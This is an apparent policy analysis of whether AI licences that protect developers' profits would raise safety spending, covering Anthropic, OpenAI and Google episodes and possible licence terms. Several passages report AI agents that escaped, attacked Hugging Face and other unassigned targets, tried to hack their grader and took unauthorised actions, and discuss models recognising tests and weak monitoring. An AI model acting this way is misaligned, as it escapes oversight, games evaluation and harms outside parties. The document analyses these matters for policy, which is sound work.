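Doubling the computing power for safety research would therefore cost Anthropic at most about $2.4 billion a year, less than 2 percent of its cash. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers would do much more safety work if they had the money. Anthropic looks more like the cash-rich drug companies that did not respond to the Medicare windfall.

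The low share may have other causes. Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so its safety researchers may already have most of what they can use. The company has also committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, which makes its $131 billion look smaller. If chips are scarce, Anthropic has to take any extra chips for safety from its customers or capability research.

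That last cost may be the largest. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. A manager who believes this will see each chip moved to safety research as lost ground. Higher profits would not reduce that loss, though a wider lead might.

Anthropic's ordinary shareholders would struggle to force it to cut safety spending. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects most of the board, while the seven co-founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on other shareholder matters. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Anthropic's safety budget therefore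 depends heavily on what seven people believe, and a licence would not directly change that. Mowshowitz also thinks the company played down to investors its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

### Safety work with commercial value

In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic says that its research on safety and interpretability (how models work internally) has "both a public benefit component and for-profit value". The for-profit value is a reason to expect Anthropic to continue this work under commercial pressure. It also means that an outsider can't treat the whole safety budget as a sacrifice for the public, or assume that the budget would grow if Anthropic had more money to give away.

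Anthropic has chosen to give away much more than it spends on safety computing. In the same announcement, it committed 5 percent of its shares to a new fund, subject to shareholders' approval, and allowed the board to add 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline. If the company is worth $1 trillion, 5 percent is $50 billion, or about 20 years of spending on safety computing at the highest estimate above.

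Anthropic's fund gives some support to the view that rich developers spend more on the public, since it grows as the company does. But the examples Anthropic gives are donations to nonprofits, payments to particular groups of people and help for workers who lose out to AI. The fund could pay for neglected safety research, such as how different companies' systems interact, but nothing requires it to, and Anthropic owns it outright.

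Anthropic measures its public contribution mainly by results. The first of the five goals in its *Public Benefit Report* is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved". In the foreword to the 2026 edition, Daniela Amodei, the company's president, writes that security teams used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. Fixing those flaws would protect people who have never used Claude, but publishing the number also advertises Claude. If a licence rewarded developers for safety work, the regulator would have to decide how much of this work to count.

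### Comparing developers

OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to long-term safety research, but the promise doesn't show how much it actually used. Anthropic acknowledges that comparisons between labs still need a common method and independent checks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates the total computing power used by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), but outsiders would need the companies' internal records to work out how much of it went to safety.

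Published research is easier to count than spending. In *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke used a language model to classify 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by title, in a sample ending in 2025. The share about safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic.

The safety share of Anthropic's published research fell while its business was growing quickly, as someone who thinks profits weaken safety investment would expect. But commenters on Finke's article pointed out serious problems with the figures. Finke missed safety posts that Anthropic publishes only on a separate alignment site, and DeepMind's total includes a lot of scientific work unrelated to chatbots. Labs also rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable, so a company could double its capability research without changing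 the safety share of what it publishes.

Safety can make up a much larger share of a developer's publications than of its spending. In December 2026, Anthropic's *Research* page listed 232 posts under seven headings, of which 124 came under alignment, interpretability or the team that stress-tests its models. If no post appears twice, that is 53 percent of the posts, compared with 6 percent of research computing. The two figures are compatible because a paper on alignment may need far less computing power than an unpublished experiment on training.

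Staff numbers are older and no easier to compare. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and a critic of the company, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of OpenAI staff working on the long-term risks of human-level AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. The same month, DeepMind researchers wrote that their team for such work had grown 39 percent in 2023 and another 37 percent so far in 2024. A company can also reduce its safety headcount by moving safety researchers into product teams, where they might do less safety work or have more influence.

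Outside ratings cover more developers. The Future of Life Institute asks independent experts to grade companies in its AI Safety Index, which Finke considers a much better measure than his own. The table combines the December 2025 grades with Conner's 2026 list of the leading American labs. Profit figures come from company accounts, and information on private companies comes mainly from press reports.

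| Developer | Market position, 2026 | Finances | Safety grade, December 2025 | Other safety measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Leading three | Lost money in 2025; 11% adjusted margin in third quarter of 2026 | C+ | 6% of research computing, July 2026; published share falling to 2025 |
| OpenAI | Leading three | Lost money in 2025 | C+ | Published share rising to 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Leading three | Parent earned about $132 billion in 2025 | C | Published share rising slightly to 2025 |
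| Meta | Behind the leaders | Earned about $60 billion in 2025 | D | – |
| xAI | Behind the leaders | Lost money in 2025 | D | – |
| Z.ai | Behind the leaders | Lost money in 2025 | D | – |
| DeepSeek | Behind the leaders | Private company | D | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | Behind the leaders | Parent made a profit in the year to March 2025 | D− | – |

The three leading labs have the three best grades. If grades were unrelated to market position, the chance of this would be one in 56. The grades show no such pattern with profit. Meta got the same grade as xAI and Z.ai, which were losing money, and Google DeepMind, which has the richest parent company, scored below two labs that were losing money.

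Leading developers may invest more in safety because of their founders' beliefs rather than because they are ahead. The people who took powerful AI seriously before most others did were also among the first to worry about it. DeepMind and OpenAI both had founders who warned about the dangers, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. The belief that AI could become powerful and dangerous could have led them both to start early and to set up safety teams. If so, licensing a developer whose founders don't share that belief would protect its profits without making it invest in safety.

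Those beliefs may also weaken. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company built around the fear that AI could end humanity, which is now losing some of the allies who helped it.

The experts who assign the grades rely largely on what companies disclose, so a company that writes good policies may score better than one that does good work but discloses little. The institute also campaigns for slower AI development, although it leaves the grading to outside experts. A C+ is not a high grade, and no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an AI catastrophe, the area where customers give developers the least reason to invest.

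This comparison covers only eight companies, which differ in many ways, so it can rule out some simple theories but can't settle which one is right. Meta's D rules out the theory that profit alone is enough.

### Whether the spending works

Even a reliable figure for safety spending would not show how safe the models were. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed the danger that the company's misaligned models might cause a catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was low, based on several claims, including that the models were unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly and that severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have escaped the company's notice. But it also listed ways this conclusion could be wrong. For example, the models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

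METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models were not yet capable of causing a catastrophe rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

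If METR is right, most of the safety comes from a source other than safety spending, and capability research is removing that source. Anthropic could therefore keep using 6 percent of its research computing for safety, or even double that share, and still become less safe as its models improved.

METR also saw examples, left out of the public version of its review, that led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's systems flag about 100,000 records of its AI agents' work each week for further checks, and that about 50 of these reach a human reviewer. That may be enough if the automated checks pick out the records that most need human review. If they don't, hiring reviewers might help more than adding computing power for safety research.

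Some safety failures have little to do with research budgets. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic left its bioweapon classifiers off for 11 months in a system its contractors used, and that the system handled 133 million exchanges in that time. Anthropic had already paid to develop the classifiers. It needed someone to check that they were running, which would have cost very little and barely appeared in any measure of safety spending. PG&E's regulators had a similar problem with the money they approved for pipelines.

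A spending figure is also only as reliable as the audit behind it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that developers log every computing job and classify it as capability research or other work. They warn that a basic version would fail if companies tried to cheat, but think extra checks could keep the error to about 6 percent. If they mean 6 percentage points of computing power, the error could be as large as the entire share Anthropic reported for safety. An error that large would make a minimum safety budget difficult to enforce.

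Competition makes such checks harder to publish. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could help other developers move faster. A licence that left Anthropic with fewer American rivals would weaken that reason for secrecy, although the company would still want to keep the information from Chinese developers.

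## How AI developers acted when their market position changed

Following one company over several years helps separate the effect of its market lead from the effect of its founders' beliefs, because its leaders mostly stay the same while its position changes. If the racing argument is right, a developer should delay more for safety when it has a comfortable lead and loosen its commitments when a rival threatens it.

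### Google before and after ChatGPT

In 2022 no AI developer was in a more comfortable position than Google. Its parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of about $60 billion that year, mainly from advertising. Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but let only small groups of outsiders try it. Its managers told staff that a chatbot that made things up could hurt Google more than it would hurt a start-up, because people trusted Google for facts.

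OpenAI, a much smaller company, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within weeks, Google's management declared a "code red", the New York Times reported. A company presentation then included proposals to "recalibrate" how much risk Google would accept and to create a "green lane" for faster reviews. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023. According to Bloomberg, one employee had pleaded with colleagues not to launch it, and the manager of a review team had overruled her staff's finding that it wasn't ready. The manager said she had told senior managers about the risks, and that they approved a limited, experimental launch.

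Google hurried to announce Bard, and an advertisement for it contained a factual mistake about a telescope. Alphabet's market value then fell by about $100 billion in a day.

Google's behavior fits the racing argument, but its earlier caution may have had little to do with safety. A chatbot that answers questions directly leaves less room for advertisements, so Google, like many incumbents, had a commercial reason to hold back a new product. ChatGPT's popularity also showed that people would forgive a chatbot's mistakes, and Google may have decided that it had overestimated the risk. A shortage of money can't explain why Google rushed.

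### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power

OpenAI was clearly ahead by early 2023. It had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after what it described as six months of work to make the model safer. No rival had a comparable model on sale, so OpenAI lost fairly little by waiting. It had been less patient with ChatGPT. The Atlantic reported that managers rushed its release partly because they had heard that Anthropic was developing a chatbot.

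In July 2023, while it was still in the lead, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". That amount was fixed at the 2023 level, but OpenAI's spending on computing has grown about threefold a year. A fifth of its 2023 spending would be about 7 percent of its 2024 spending and 2 percent of its 2025 spending.

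Six people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to the promised amount (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). Managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. One source said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of the total in the last year. Tech Brew, summarising a later New Yorker investigation, puts the team's actual share at 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

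OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Office politics may explain part of this. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman in November 2023, and five of Kahn's sources said the team's trouble getting chips got worse after Altman returned, though another said the problem had existed from the beginning. After Leike left, Altman and Greg Brockman said safety work should concentrate on testing models under development, so OpenAI may have moved some resources to a different kind of safety work.

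Even so, this episode counts against the idea that a lead makes a developer devote more resources to safety. No competitor was close enough to force OpenAI to break its promise. The team was competing for chips with OpenAI's own products and other research, and a licence that kept out rivals would not end that competition.

### Shorter tests and late documents in 2025

OpenAI's lead had shrunk by 2025. In January, after DeepSeek released a strong model, R1, Altman wrote that having a new competitor was invigorating and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". In April the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check its newest models for dangerous abilities, when it had previously allowed months. One person who tested GPT-4 said that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing.

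The newspaper's sources blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Both explanations could be true. OpenAI was also releasing models more often, so each new model may have differed less from one the company had already tested. But automated tests check for dangers that somebody has already thought of, so they would be a poor substitute for two months of exploration.

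In the same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out what safeguards its models need. Under a new clause, OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

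The clause makes some sense, because a company protects fewer people by refusing to give dangerous help if criminals can already get it from another company's model. But the clause also lets the least careful frontier developer lower the standard for a more careful one. An American licence could exclude a careless American company, but a release in China could still give OpenAI grounds to use the clause.

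Other developers published their safety documents late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a safety document about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its safety document in August. Google was among the leaders and xAI was behind them, so lateness doesn't seem to depend on market position. The delays don't suggest a lack of money either, because such documents cost very little compared with training a model.

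### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The policy required Anthropic to have matching safeguards if a model reached a specified level of ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate protection.

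On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, trace how the promise had already weakened. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second, from October 2024, allowed it if any competitor passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The third has three parts:

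- Anthropic will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do.
- It recommends stronger measures, including security that could stop governments from stealing its models, to the industry as a whole without promising to adopt them alone.
- It will publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for loosening its commitment. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. It also argued that careless rivals would set the pace if it stopped alone. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that "this situation has not yet arisen", so the company was acting on a threat it expected.

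At the time, Anthropic was the largest seller of language models to businesses, by Menlo's estimate, but its lead over other American labs was short. It may also have had commercial reasons for the change. Its models were approaching thresholds that would have required very expensive safeguards or a halt. Within the next four months it also filed to sell shares to the public, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, and a promise to stop work would have worried investors. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold.

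They were unhappy about the change at first but came to see it more favourably, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. By making the change, Anthropic avoided a possible future halt but lost some people's trust.

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's new policy is to adopt stronger measures only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic is making nearly the same argument about itself that optimists about licensing make about developers with protected profits. But Anthropic decides what counts as a clear lead, so a licence that gave it one might not trigger the stronger measures.

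### Claude Mythos Preview

Two months later, Anthropic had a clear lead in one area, hacking. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at hacking for general release. It gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. In a June review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

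On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. General customers had waited about two months for Anthropic to add safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The government forced Fable 5's withdrawal three days after its release.

Amodei lists the Mythos delay among safety decisions that were commercially costly, but doesn't say how much it cost. Anthropic may have had other motives. A model that large takes a lot of computing power to serve, and a company short of chips might have limited access anyway. Calling a model too dangerous to sell is also good publicity. Mowshowitz, who reproduces Amodei's list, accepts that the decisions were costly but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

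This is the clearest example of a developer using a lead to wait. A rival with an equally capable model could have sold it to the customers Anthropic was turning away. But the wait also had an obvious use, since each flaw the selected organisations fixed left one fewer for criminals to exploit later. A developer might find it harder to justify waiting two months for research with no clear end point.

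### Pauses after the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's escaped agents broke into companies including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) summarises Amodei's account, in which the agents attacked targets nobody had told them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them.

OpenAI paused training for two weeks and introduced new security rules, according to an item dated 18 August on Fortune's *OpenAI* page. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents revealed in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

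Neither company has said what its pause cost. Under the racing argument, close rivals like these should have been unable to stop, yet both did. They may have had no choice, because a company whose agents have just broken out of a test needs to repair the test before it can safely run another, and both had seen the government force Anthropic to withdraw its best models in June. Stopping was also less risky because each company did so while the other was in difficulty.

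Anthropic was less cautious in public. It told Congress that incidents of this kind were best understood as the result of a "misconfiguration" rather than as evidence of misaligned goals, according to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz reproduces. Anthropic later retreated from that position, and Amodei has agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

### The delay of November 2026

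On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced two separate delays, which some news reports treated as one.

Anthropic postponed its next model's *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. The delay will last at least six weeks, and Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, as ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports.

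The other delay applies to releases and has no fixed length. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models and that some launches have been delayed. Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Customers can still use the models already on sale.

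Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security, on top of dozens it had already moved (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later ones more capable. Amodei's proposed law would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days.

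### What the November delay cost

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up nearly half its lead. METR has estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, so it now makes about as much progress in six weeks as it did in twelve then.

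The cost in lost sales is harder to estimate. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $1.3 billion a week. If its next model would raise revenue by 10 percent, releasing it six weeks late would cost Anthropic roughly $780 million, less than 1 percent of the $81 billion it had just raised by selling shares.

The delay might cost much less than that. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. The evaluators now embedded at Anthropic could also check for one and publish their findings, if their agreements allow it.

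Investors didn't seem worried by the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it was announced, adding roughly $260 billion to the company's value, based on the Associated Press's estimate that it was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. The delay may not have caused the rise, because Anthropic also published new results on cryptography that day, after a weekend of rumours about a breakthrough. Even so, the rise should somewhat reassure a developer that expects investors to punish any delay.

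### Testing the two predictions

The table sets each episode against what the racing argument would predict.

| Episode | Position | What the developer did | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | Rich but newly threatened | Sped up safety reviews | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-4, 2022–23 | Well ahead | Spent six months on safety before release | Yes |
| OpenAI, Superalignment, 2023–24 | Well ahead | Withheld promised computing power | No |
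| OpenAI, 2025 | Losing its lead | Shortened tests; added the clause on rivals | Yes |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Narrowly ahead | Dropped its promise to pause | Partly |
| Anthropic, Mythos, April 2026 | Well ahead in hacking ability | Held back general release for two months | Yes |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, summer 2026 | Close rivals | Paused training after incidents | No |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Narrowly ahead | Delayed training and releases | Partly |

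The evidence is better for the prediction that threatened firms loosen their standards. Google and OpenAI both did so soon after a rival surprised them, and Altman said publicly that he would bring releases forward. But competition has increased in most years since 2022, so its effects are hard to distinguish from those of other changes over the same period, such as the automation of testing. Journalists are also more likely to report a broken promise than a kept one.

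Being ahead had less consistent effects. Some leading developers waited, but OpenAI under-resourced its safety team when its lead was largest. This may be partly because people who run AI companies see a lead as something to protect. Calvin's list includes a remark from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei makes a milder version of this argument in his November essay, where he says that a company has more influence over others when it leads, though being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this strategy encourages rivals to race towards more powerful AI as well as towards better safety practices. A developer that believes its lead is good for safety will be reluctant to give much of it up.

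Promises were also a poor guide to developers' behaviour. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to safety research and didn't deliver it. In February, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause training, but it paused training in the summer and delayed it again in November, when no rule required it to.

### Why Anthropic changed course

Anthropic's reversal is the most informative comparison. The same people ran the company in February and November, and it was narrowly ahead of its American rivals both times, so something other than its rank probably changed its behaviour.

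The $81 billion Anthropic raised in its share sale can't have started the change. Anthropic had paused training in the summer and Amodei had called for a slowdown in September, both before the sale, and the company already had $131 billion, so it could afford to wait without the new money. The sale may have affected when Anthropic announced the delay, though. The announcement came in November, 11 days after the shares began trading, and telling investors beforehand that the next model would be late might have lowered the share price.

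Public incidents fit the timing better. The summer pause came directly after them, and in September Amodei cited two reasons for slowing down, the Hugging Face attack and recursive self-improvement. He said that no incident caused the November delay, but the July events could have raised his standards without any new failure in the autumn.

Government pressure also increased. Stan reports that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and the forced withdrawal in June showed how quickly officials could stop its sales. In November, the Democrats won a majority in Congress, and their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had promised to make AI regulation a priority. The new Congress meets in January, as the six weeks end, and a company asking for a law to slow down the whole industry is more persuasive if it has already slowed down itself.

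Critics were pressing Anthropic too. Nolan reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. If staff and recruits shared the critics' doubts, the delay may have helped Anthropic keep people it could not easily replace.

Anthropic's own policy may have contributed to the delay of its next model. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, notes that the company had said weeks earlier that it had reached its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Version 3.4 of the policy ties that threshold to goals for better security and systematic alignment checks, and the delay is meant to improve both.

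Anthropic's lead may also have been more secure than it looked. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems that autumn, and that Chinese developers had fallen further behind because American labs had made distillation harder. If so, Anthropic could wait with less risk of being overtaken in November than in February, and the delay would fit the racing argument after all. But the commenter gave no figures, and Meserole testified that the American lead had shrunk to between four and six months, which counts against the claim about Chinese developers.

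Competitors haven't obviously slowed down in response. The day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models' abilities, according to Constantin. If Google or OpenAI overtakes Anthropic before January and Anthropic still extends the delay, that would be good evidence a developer can stay cautious without a lead. If Anthropic starts training on schedule, it will be hard to tell whether it did so because its safeguards had improved enough or because its rivals had come too close.

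## Licence terms and their enforcement on a few firms

Anthropic voluntarily postponed its next model in November and can end the delay at any time. A licence could make such caution compulsory and require developers to spend part of the profits it protects from competition on safety. Whether this worked would depend on the licence's terms and on whether officials would punish a company whose models the country relies on.

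### Minimum safety budgets

The best-known proposal comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), in which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. More recent work tends to measure computing power instead of money. Gan models a 25 percent minimum, and the logging system that Dean and Larsen propose could be used to check whether firms meet such a minimum.

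A budget rule would address the main weakness of protected profits, which is that nothing obliges a firm to spend them on safety. But someone has to define safety work, and a developer can often meet the target by changing its labels. Here is an invented developer with a research budget of $10 billion:

| Work | Spending | Label before the rule | Label after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on misalignment and catastrophic risk | $0.6 billion | Safety | Safety |
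| Training models to follow instructions | $1.2 billion | Product | Safety |
| Reducing factual errors | $0.9 billion | Product | Safety |
| Protecting the company's computers | $0.7 billion | Operations | Safety |
| Other research on capabilities | $6.6 billion | Capabilities | Capabilities |

The relabelling raises the developer's reported safety share from 6 to 34 percent, enough to satisfy a one-third rule, without changing the work anyone does. The new labels are plausible, because a model that ignores instructions is less safe, and so is a lab that thieves can break into.

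The developer could also shrink the budget that the rule applies to. If it moved $4 billion of its capability research into a product division, its research budget would fall to $6 billion, and its required safety spending would fall from $3.3 billion to $2 billion.

A rule that counted only the first row and set the minimum at 10 percent would require the developer to add $400 million of new work on the most neglected problems. The one-third rule requires it to add none, even though it sounds much stricter.

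Some evidence on how much firms cheat comes from China, which taxed companies at a lower rate if they spent more than a set share of their sales on research. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) estimated that about 24 percent of the research spending these companies reported was relabelled from other expenses. Most of the spending was therefore real, but AI developers would probably have more room to relabel, because the boundary between safety and product work is less clear than the one between research and office costs.

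Safety spending can be useless even when a developer reports it honestly. A developer that must spend $1 billion on safety has no financial reason to spend it well, and it may prefer research that also helps its products.

### Safety results as a condition of release

A regulator could require a model to pass safety tests before release and let the developer decide how much to spend on passing them. The developer's protected profits would give it a strong reason to pass. If a new model would add $2 billion a year in profit, each month of delay costs the developer about $170 million. It would pay up to that much to pass a month sooner, whether the money makes the model safer or only better at the test.

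Passing a safety test is stronger evidence that a model is safe when the test is harder to game. In a hypothetical example, 5 percent of new models are dangerous, and the test passes every safe model and catches 60 percent of the dangerous ones. About 2 percent of the models that pass are then dangerous. If developers learn to train for the test and it catches only 20 percent of dangerous models, that figure rises to about 4 percent, close to the 5 percent among all new models.

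If a licence allows release only when test results are good, the developer also has a reason not to look for danger in its own model. Paediatric exclusivity avoids this problem by giving drug companies longer market exclusivity regardless of what their studies find. A regulator that set such a release condition would need outsiders to choose and run the tests.

The timing of outside testing is also a problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, and that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from models that companies use internally. A licence could also set conditions on training and internal use, but the regulator would then need people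 inside the company for most of the year.

### Liability

Under liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes and decides for itself how to avoid it, so the regulator doesn't need to know which precautions work. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball), Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center names "robust legal liability" as one of the few ways to reduce AI's risks to the public.

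Liability works badly for catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. An accident with a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing $2 trillion in damage has an expected cost of $2 billion a year. A developer worth $500 billion can lose only $500 billion, so its own expected loss is $500 million a year, and it refuses a precaution that would remove the danger for $1 billion a year. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount insurers were willing to cover.

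In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil suggests making developers pay after smaller accidents instead. If an incident caused $10 million in damage but could have been a $2 trillion disaster, a court would add punitive damages for the risk the developer ran. At odds of 1 in 1,000, that might be $2 billion, which the developer could afford. But courts would struggle to estimate the odds, and the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages more than nine times compensatory damages will rarely be constitutional. Congress would probably have to change the law first.

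Developers already face some legal risk. Duball reports that a legal advocacy group and a law firm are suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and that Anthropic's prospectus warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A licence could strengthen this legal pressure by requiring insurance, but companies that accept a licence tend to ask for protection from lawsuits in return, which could weaken it.

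### A shared research fund

Some research is worth doing for the industry but not for any one firm. If a project costs $300 million and is worth $150 million to each of three developers, none will pay for it alone. If they split the cost equally, each gains $50 million. Each would still prefer that the other two pay, so a voluntary fund is likely to stay small. The AI Safety Fund that the Frontier Model Forum announced in 2023 started with a little over $10 million.

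A licence could impose a levy on revenue. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, a 1 percent levy would raise about $670 million a year from that company alone. A levy is harder to evade than a minimum budget because the firm can't spend the money on its own products. It is also well suited to funding research that customers never pay for.

If the licence required developers to pay into a research fund, they might cut their own safety research. If they also controlled the fund, they would probably steer it towards work they could use. An independent board could choose the projects instead, but many projects would need access to the developers' unreleased models, so the licence would have to require that access as well as the payments.

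### Licences that expire

A five-year licence lets the government replace a careless firm when the licence expires, without having to prove a violation. It also restores some of the threat from newcomers that a cap on the number of licences removes.

A licence that expires is worth less, so its holder has less to lose. The licence in the earlier example, which protects $10 billion a year and is worth $100 billion, would be worth only about $55 billion if the government decided every five years by coin toss whether to renew it. Under the licence-loss formula from banking, a safety shortcut worth $15 billion to the firm would then have to raise the chance of losing the licence by 27 percentage points, instead of 15, to deter the firm. If renewal were certain for a firm with a good safety record, the licence would keep its full value. Renewal therefore encourages caution only if it depends on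 the safety record, which officials would have to judge from a few years that may include no serious accidents.

Governments rarely replace an incumbent. Zupan (1989) reported that American cities had replaced the cable television operator in only 7 of 3,516 renewal decisions. It is hard to believe that the operator deserved to keep its franchise in all the other cases. For a city, replacing an operator meant finding another company willing to take over the network and risking an interruption to service.

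An AI regulator would have a similar problem, since a company without a licence can't show that it can build a frontier model safely. The regulator could let unlicensed firms train models slightly below the frontier and compare their safety work with the incumbents'. This would keep some challengers in business, but they would have to fund years of work before they had a chance of earning protected profits.

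### Why few firms are easier to watch and harder to punish

All these terms depend on a regulator that can detect violations and is willing to act on them. Having few developers helps with the first and hurts the second. The table compares two invented industries, each with 300 inspectors:

| | 3 developers | 30 developers |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors for each developer | 100 | 10 |
| Chance of catching a violation | 80% | 30% |
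| Chance of a suspension once caught | 20% | 90% |
| Overall chance of a suspension | 16% | 27% |

The regulator sees far more when it oversees three developers instead of thirty, but its threat to suspend one is less credible. If developers are all the same size, suspending one of thirty inconveniences about 3 percent of customers. Suspending one of three leaves a third of customers looking for a replacement, and the other two may not have enough chips to serve them. The developers know this and may reasonably conclude that the regulator won't suspend them.

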